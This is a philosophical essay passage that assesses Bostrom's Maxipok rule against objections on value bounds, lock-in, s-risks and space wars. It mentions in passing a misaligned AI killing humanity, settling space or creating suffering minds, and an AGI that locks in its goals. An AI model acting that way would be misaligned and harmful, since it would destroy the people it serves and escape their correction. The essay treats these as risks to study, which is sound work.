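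An upper limit on value can change whether a world government is worth forming. Suppose the value of a future with total well-being n is 1 − e^(−n), which can never exceed 1. If n is 5, the value is about 0.993. Reducing n by 5%, to 4.75, lowers the value by only about 0.2%. A world government that reduced total well-being by 5% would then be worth forming to remove a 1% extinction risk.

But the limit has to lie in a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it, but high enough that we are still far below it. Otherwise, there would be little to gain from a long future. The well-being of alien civilizations may also count towards the total. If it does, humanity can change that total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line. A 5% loss in humanity's future would again remove about 5% of the value at stake. Badness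 may also have no corresponding lower limit. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already argued against the idea that near-best futures are easy to reach, in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), one of the "Better Futures" essays published by the research organization Forethought.

**The best uses of resources.** Perhaps the best way to use matter and energy produces vastly more value than almost any other likely use. If so, almost every civilization would achieve only a tiny fraction of the value achieved by one that finds this use and adopts it everywhere. MacAskill and Assadi test a version of this idea in which the other worthwhile uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best.

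The evidence for this comes mostly from human experience and is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Since humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, we can infer little from this evidence about what other minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right.

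### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose groups pursuing the best use control 60% of resources, and everyone else achieves a thousandth as much value per unit of resources with the remaining 40%. The future then has about 60% of the maximum value. Increasing the first groups' share to 61% raises its value by about 1.7%, which is more than removing a 1% extinction risk would add.

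This is probably the strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it does not depend on a particular theory of value. It works best if only a few groups divide up space. One commenter on the paper pointed out that with a vast number of groups, their differences may average out, so that all surviving futures are about equally good and the main task is to survive until the division. That reply depends on the groups' values being largely independent. If they inherit their values from the same few governments or AI systems, early decisions could raise or lower the average.

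MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. If we average a distribution that has two peaks with others that don't, the result will usually have some probability in the middle. In the world government case, suppose the 5% loss occurs only if Dichotomy is false, because if it is true, civilization would converge on a near-best future anyway. If the stakes are otherwise equal, the expected loss exceeds the 1% gain when we give Dichotomy less than an 80% probability.

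If the best futures would be far more valuable under Dichotomy than otherwise, Dichotomy could dominate the calculation even at a low probability. Some ways of comparing value between moral theories have this result when the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest. But the same methods give even more weight to theories on which the best uses are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better, unless we think those theories are proportionally less likely. Expected value then grows without limit, which brings back the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous values.

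### Do other changes last?

A 5% loss matters this much only if it is permanent. If the world government fell after a thousand years and civilization then recovered fully for the rest of a billion years, the loss would be 200,000 times smaller than the gain from removing the extinction risk. Some people expect the effects of everything short of extinction to fade eventually, including those of dictatorships, world wars and changes in moral values.

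MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view supports only maximizing the probability that civilization of human origin survives, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. If all regimes eventually fall, a totalitarian world government is not an existential catastrophe. And if AI systems killed every human but built a civilization of their own, civilization of human origin would have survived. Followers of the narrower rule would therefore have little reason to work on AI alignment, although unaligned AI is the largest existential risk on Ord's list.

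MacAskill and Assadi reject the view because they think lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. AGI could make it possible, because an AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with earlier versions to make sure its goals had not changed. Space settlement could also lead to lock-in, because the distances between stars may make a settled system so easy to defend that whoever arrives first can keep it indefinitely. Shorter-lived events could matter by affecting who is in charge when these technologies arrive. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, and develop AGI in that time.

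All this concerns technology that nobody has built. A commenter noted that an AGI would keep learning about the world, which could change how it understood the concepts in its goals. Experts also disagree about whether lock-in is more likely than extinction. In a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill called lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

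The 5% loss from the world government outweighs a 1% extinction risk only if the chance that the loss is both real and permanent exceeds 20%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such differences affect the long-term future at all, and a 30% chance that the government would be permanent, should put the expected loss at 0.75%. That is less than the 1% risk, so they should form the government. Rejecting Maxipok's advice in this case therefore requires being fairly confident that the government would last, as well as doubting Dichotomy.

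In place of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Besides existential risks, these might include the legal rights of digital minds, how resources in space are divided and the design of a world government. One approach is to delay lock-in, for example by requiring countries to renew major treaties periodically or temporarily banning space settlement. Another is to improve what gets locked in, by spreading power more widely or encouraging moral reflection beforehand.

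### Maxipok as a heuristic

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the rule in comments on the 2026 work, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He argued that it makes little sense to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic. A heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with others that people might realistically use. A single case where Maxipok fails, like the world government, does not show how it compares with those alternatives overall.

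Cotton-Barratt also thought MacAskill and Assadi were arguing against a stronger principle than Bostrom's. They restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be near-best, or close to it, at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact overall must achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible impact from reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubted that he would have accepted this even when he broadly agreed with Maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, and evidence that people who followed that guidance would do more good. He welcomed the paper's suggestions but did not think MacAskill and Assadi had argued that pursuing them would be better than following Maxipok.

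Cotton-Barratt found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggested that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, which a follower of Maxipok would already try to prevent. On this view, the hypothetical 5% loss is unusually mild, and a real government that locked in authoritarian control might well lose far more value. He accepted exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its resources well and one that does not.

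This is a good defence of Maxipok as a rule of thumb, but it does not justify using the rule when there is clear evidence that a safety measure would do moderate and permanent harm. Cotton-Barratt gave his claim about most lock-ins as an intuition, and it needs more support if the rule is to guide decisions about permanent institutions.

Before the 2026 paper appeared, Cotton-Barratt had proposed a second goal to complement Maxipok. He wrote in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* that near-optimal futures come from "having a good reflective process steering things". If people or institutions that reason well about values gain lasting influence, they can correct other mistakes, and they have reason to hand power to successors who reason at least as well. Good reflective government could therefore be as self-sustaining as extinction. Cotton-Barratt did not think we understand it well enough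 to commit to a particular design, and he worried about leaving out something essential. For now, he favoured encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation. He was sceptical of most other attempts to lock in improvements because they could prevent later generations from reconsidering.

Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on, which matters for a rule meant to guide humanity as a whole. One commenter on the 2026 paper observed that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision procedure, to make permanent. This difficulty is a stronger objection to choosing what to lock in than to delaying lock-in, since rivals can agree to postpone a decision without agreeing on the answer.

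### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum held a week-long debate on a similar choice. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked whether the next available person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by making the future better if we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI takeover that killed every human could count as survival, and much work on AI alignment fell on the "better futures" side. Under Maxipok, the same work reduces existential risk. The debate was therefore a better test of the narrower rule about survival than of Maxipok.

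Supporters of extinction prevention mostly argued that extra effort achieves more there. Buck, a participant in Tremlett's thread, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder to make progress on. Tremlett was uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, because visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Another participant in the *Discussion Thread* worried that trying to improve the future instead would be a contest for control, since capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5% less for everyone else.

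People on the other side stressed neglect. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill argued that nearly everyone already has a reason to prevent extinction. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, he calculated that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for much smaller trade-offs could support this conclusion. In response to the worry about tractability, MacAskill cited the history of AI safety. He had once thought the field offered little useful work, but it now supports dozens of organizations.

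To quantify the case for better futures, the AI researcher Tyler John estimated that a spacefaring civilization would achieve only about 0.0001% of the possible value by default. Preventing extinction would then secure one millionth of the maximum, while a one percentage point increase in the chance of using 1% of the universe optimally would be worth a hundred times as much. But a future that permanently achieved only a millionth of its potential would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, of the kind he calls a flawed realization. If John is right, a follower of Maxipok should try to improve that future too. His estimate is a reason not to focus only on extinction, but Maxipok never recommended that focus.

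Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, thought that on the world's current course there was about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out life on Earth this century. He thought this left too little time for other improvements to matter. John also put more resources into reducing extinction risk in practice, partly because he did not want to die young.

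Several participants doubted that the two kinds of work were separate. One critic in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* complained that few projects predictably do one without the other. When someone in the symposium asked what would change in practice, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples, since a more careful transition to superintelligence would help with both. OscarD did suggest that a focus on extinction favours research on controlling AI systems and protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, while a focus on better futures favours work on the rights of digital minds.

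## Futures that contain vast suffering

Some futures might be worse than no future at all. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead requires the suffering to be significant compared with how much we should expect in the future. Under this second definition, a disaster that caused more suffering than all of history might not count if the expected amount were much larger still.

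*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) describes three types of s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering that exceeds today's by several orders of magnitude. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. Factory farming causes suffering in this way, though not on the scale of an s-risk. In the future, an AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds to predict how people behave, and those minds might suffer. Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, perhaps out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. Baumann worries less about these, partly because nobody has observed life elsewhere.

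The likelihood of such futures is very uncertain. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only superintelligence and artificial minds that can feel. They could happen without cruelty, since the first such minds might be unable to use language, and their makers could cause them to suffer without noticing.

But a misaligned AI could kill everyone even if machines can never feel anything, whereas most of these scenarios depend on machines that can. That should make s-risks less likely than extinction from AI, though nobody knows by how much. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that there are many possible routes to vast suffering, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of nearly 10%.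 The actual routes are not independent, however, because many of them are impossible if machines cannot feel.

### Which of these futures count as OK

If humanity reached technological maturity and then filled the universe with misery, it would realize none of the possible value, so the result would be a flawed realization. In a smaller example from Bostrom, a few people live miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. A follower of Maxipok would try to prevent both outcomes.

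Futures that mix suffering with greater happiness are harder to classify. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber all humans who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one, but they would make up only one in ten billion of the future population. If each unhappy life cancels out one happy life, the loss is negligible and the outcome is OK.

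Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. If the two count equally, its value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, half that of a wholly happy universe. This outcome is borderline if losing 50% of the possible value counts as an existential catastrophe, and comfortably OK if the threshold is a 90% loss. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the universe's value is zero and it is an existential catastrophe.

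Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, which fare differently under the rule:

| Outcome | What happens | Under Maxipok |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history | OK if the future is good enough overall |
| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | OK if later happiness makes up for it |
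| Pan-generational net suffering | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones across all the lives ever lived | Almost certainly an existential catastrophe |

### A measure that passes the test and does harm

Under Maxipok, avoiding the worst futures is no more important than avoiding extinction. Suppose a hypothetical safety measure lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points and raises the risk of a future full of suffering by one. If no other risks change, Maxipok favors the measure because it raises the probability of an OK outcome by one point.

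| Outcome | Value | Probability without the measure | Probability with it | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 80% | 81% | +1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 19% | 17% | 0 |
| Suffering future | −1,000 | 1% | 2% | −10 |

The measure raises the chance of an OK outcome by one percentage point, so a follower of Maxipok would adopt it, even though it lowers expected value from 70 to 61.

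The argument for Maxipok assumed that our actions hardly affect C, the average value of the future if there is an existential catastrophe. Here the measure lowers C from −50 to about −105, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes involve suffering. The impact formula that MacAskill and Assadi use would also leave out this loss, because it sets the value of catastrophe at zero.

The same flaw affects which risks people work on. Moving one point of probability from extinction to the good future gains 1, while moving one point from the suffering future to the good future gains 11. Maxipok ranks the two changes equally because each adds one point to the chance of an OK outcome.

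Preventing extinction can also raise s-risk even if the intervention has no side effects, because it leaves more futures in which things can go wrong. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future will be either good or full of suffering, with the values above. Survival is then better than extinction in expectation only if the chance of the suffering future is below one in eleven. A follower of Maxipok would prevent extinction even if that chance were 99%.

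### What Bostrom conceded

Bostrom conceded in 2013 that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one, but in his example the worse one was otherwise certain to happen. The safety measure above is harmful even though it makes the worse catastrophe only one percentage point more likely, so the problem arises in more cases than his concession suggests.

In a note to the same paper, Bostrom wrote that humanity should ideally acquire the means to commit "collective euthanasia", in the fairly unlikely case that people decide, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end would be better than going on. He added that having the means might help only if humanity were first wise enough not to use them by mistake.

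In the email to Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that reducing the probability of outcomes with negative value is "obviously important". He mentioned it while discussing second-order effects that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out. In the example above, however, the correction for such outcomes is ten times as large as the gain that Maxipok counts. The correction is small, as "second-order" suggests, only if such futures are very unlikely or not much worse than extinction.

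### How far the objection depends on values

The result depends heavily on the value of −1,000. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering symmetrically. Sotala and Gloor explain that, on this view, 10^20 happy lives may be as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. If the suffering future matched the good future in size and intensity, its value would be −100, and the safety measure would leave expected value unchanged.

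Maxipok can still go wrong on this view. If a measure lowered extinction risk by three percentage points but raised the risk of the suffering future by two, the chance of an OK outcome would rise by one point, but expected value would fall by 1. The objection therefore doesn't require giving suffering extra weight, although extra weight makes it stronger.

Suffering-focused views give extra weight to preventing suffering, for various reasons. Some people think it matters more to help those who exist than to create new happy people. Others think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that happiness is only the absence of suffering. Prioritarians, who give more weight to helping people the worse off they are, may reach similar conclusions.

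The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering, and on how much happiness someone thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. If the expected ratio is 20 to 1, someone who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering would buy the tickets, but someone who requires a hundred would not.

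If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, the center thinks the ratio is above one, and plausibly quite a bit higher. Some prominent effective altruists had privately suggested a million to one, which the center considers far too high. It also notes that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and extremely good futures, so a typical future is less likely to be positive than the average suggests.

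These views lead to different priorities. According to Daniel, building disaster shelters or preventing a deadly pandemic makes survival more likely but does little to change how the future goes if humanity survives. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that shelters might make the future worse if the survivors rebuilt with worse values or fiercer arms races. A misaligned AI, by contrast, could itself settle space and create suffering minds, so some work on AI safety reduces both extinction risk and s-risk.

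Even within AI safety, preventing extinction and preventing vast suffering can require different measures. Daniel gives a toy example in which someone ensures that a superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction but would end any suffering the AI was causing. An attempt at alignment that almost succeeds could also cause more suffering than one that fails completely. If people built an AI to create as many happy minds as possible but slightly misdefined happiness, it might create vast numbers of minds that suffer. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with minds would have less reason to create them.

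### If goodness has a limit and badness has none

Defending Maxipok by appeal to an upper limit on value could backfire. To show why, MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future called "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

Suppose this future is coming unless someone builds a powerful technology. The technology would either end civilization painlessly beforehand, with probability p, or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, building the technology is better when

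10(1 − p) < 1,

that is, when p is above 0.9. (The published text says below 0.1, apparently because it mixes up the two probabilities.) MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to size in this way. They also argue that one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger, so badness has no lower limit.

If goodness does have a limit, and a happy society in one solar system nearly reaches it, the consequences are startling. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. Let the limit be worth 1, and suppose that a hell in one system is as bad as that happy society is good. Filling every system with suffering would then be worth −10^22. If q is the probability that this happens and every other future reaches the limit, the expected value of survival is

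(1 − q) − q × 10^22,

which is negative if q is more than about one in 10^22. On this view, one of the best things to do might be to promote human extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. A future with many good civilizations would not be safe either. If 1% of the star systems were hells, their badness would be about 10^20, while the goodness of all the rest could not exceed 1.

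MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for theories with an upper limit, and do not recommend extinction. The result also weakens one attraction of such theories, that they stop tiny chances of enormous goods from dominating our decisions. Without a lower limit, tiny chances of enormous evils dominate instead. A lower limit would prevent this, but it is difficult to accept that making a vast hell ten times larger might then hardly matter.

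### Would anyone stay in a life worse than nothing?

One commenter on the 2026 paper doubted that the future could contain many lives worse than nothing. If a life is worse than nothing when the person living it would prefer to die, such lives should be rare as long as people can end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists, and thought this worth guarding against.

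Some evidence suggests that people judge certain lives to be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom considered being unable to get out of bed, or relying on a feeding tube, to be worse than death. These patients may have been predicting how they would feel rather than reporting from experience, but people with serious conditions have chosen voluntary euthanasia in countries that allow it.

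That supports the commenter's point for people who are free to choose, but many s-risks involve beings who are not. A chicken in a battery cage cannot choose to die, and neither could a simulated mind if its owner controlled the computer. Daniel illustrates this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a digital copy of a woman refuses to run her owner's smart home. The operator speeds up time for the copy, so she spends many months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He makes her suffer only to get her to obey.

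A better reason for optimism is that more people want to create good things than bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that some future actors will try to maximize the good and far fewer will try to maximize the bad. This imbalance could make survival worthwhile if goodness and badness are both unlimited, but it could hardly reduce the chance of a universal hell to less than one in 10^22.

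### Cooperation and moral uncertainty

Even people who expect survival to go badly have reasons not to oppose it. The Center on Long-Term Risk urges them to cooperate with people who want humanity to have a long future, since both sides would lose from fighting. It also appeals to moral uncertainty, which can be pictured as a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible one finds it. The members who care most about suffering would get many votes but would have to compromise with the rest. Sotala and Gloor accordingly recommend looking for ways to reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of vast suffering without increasing the other.

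Survival also gives people time to learn what is valuable. Bostrom argued that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognize value and use it to guide the future. His argument applies to suffering-focused views too, because a wiser civilization might prevent suffering that we would overlook. But greater wisdom helps only if the people or AI systems in charge care about what they learn, and in the worst futures they probably wouldn't.

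Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, proposes a firmer limit, that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The argument does not rely on adding up happiness and suffering. Knutsson considers it acceptable to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but not to endanger them just to make someone else's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls such added pleasure a pure benefit, meaning a gain that does not reduce anything bad, and considers it especially wrong to impose a risk of extreme suffering on people without their consent for the sake of a pure benefit.

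This seriously challenges Bostrom's argument, because most of the value it counts comes from creating happy people who would otherwise never exist. It is a weaker objection to preventing extinction for the sake of people now alive, who would be saved from death, as the injured person might be. Taken strictly, the limit would also rule out a large reduction in extinction risk if it raised s-risk by one in a billion, so Knutsson's "generally" is important.

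### Torres's argument that Maxipok could be catastrophic

The philosopher Émile Torres argued that following Maxipok could itself lead to catastrophe. When Torres presented the argument for discussion online in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, one participant summarized it as the claim that settling space would lead to wars and enormous suffering. As humanity spread, it would split into many species and cultures that had very different minds and technologies and might not understand one another. In a related paper, Torres argued that only a superintelligent singleton, a single authority with control over everyone, could prevent constant war on Earth.

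One participant answered that Maxipok is mostly about preventing extinction, not settling space. Torres replied that the aim of avoiding existential catastrophe is to reach technological maturity, which requires space settlement. This is not quite right, because Bostrom's definition requires only that a mature civilization be able to develop and use such technologies quickly. But nearly all the future lives in Bostrom's larger estimate are in space, and giving up settlement forever would lose most of humanity's potential. A follower of Maxipok would therefore want to settle space eventually, though they could wait a long time to do it safely. Another participant similarly said that a successful launch matters more than an early one.

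The participant who thought Maxipok was mostly about extinction also argued that life is intrinsically good and that much greater pleasure would dilute the suffering from wars. This argument may satisfy a classical utilitarian, but people with suffering-focused views would reject its assumptions. Another participant thought that civilizations with many kinds of minds would be stronger than uniform ones, and more peaceful because they would be used to living with difference. The participant admitted that this might be too optimistic.

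Bostrom had already described something like the danger that worries Torres. In his 2013 paper, one form of flawed realization is a mature civilization that starts well but is bound to decline, perhaps because it has split into factions that fight or waste the resources of space in a race to claim them. Bostrom thought never-ending war unlikely, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it, but he counted the permanent decline as an existential catastrophe. Maxipok therefore gives its followers a reason to establish good global coordination before anyone settles other stars. Torres's argument is a stronger objection to expanding as fast as possible than to Maxipok, unless the only alternative to a future of endless war is extinction.

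If settled star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Assadi suggest, wars between them may be rare, but outsiders would also find it hard to stop a group from torturing minds in its own territory.
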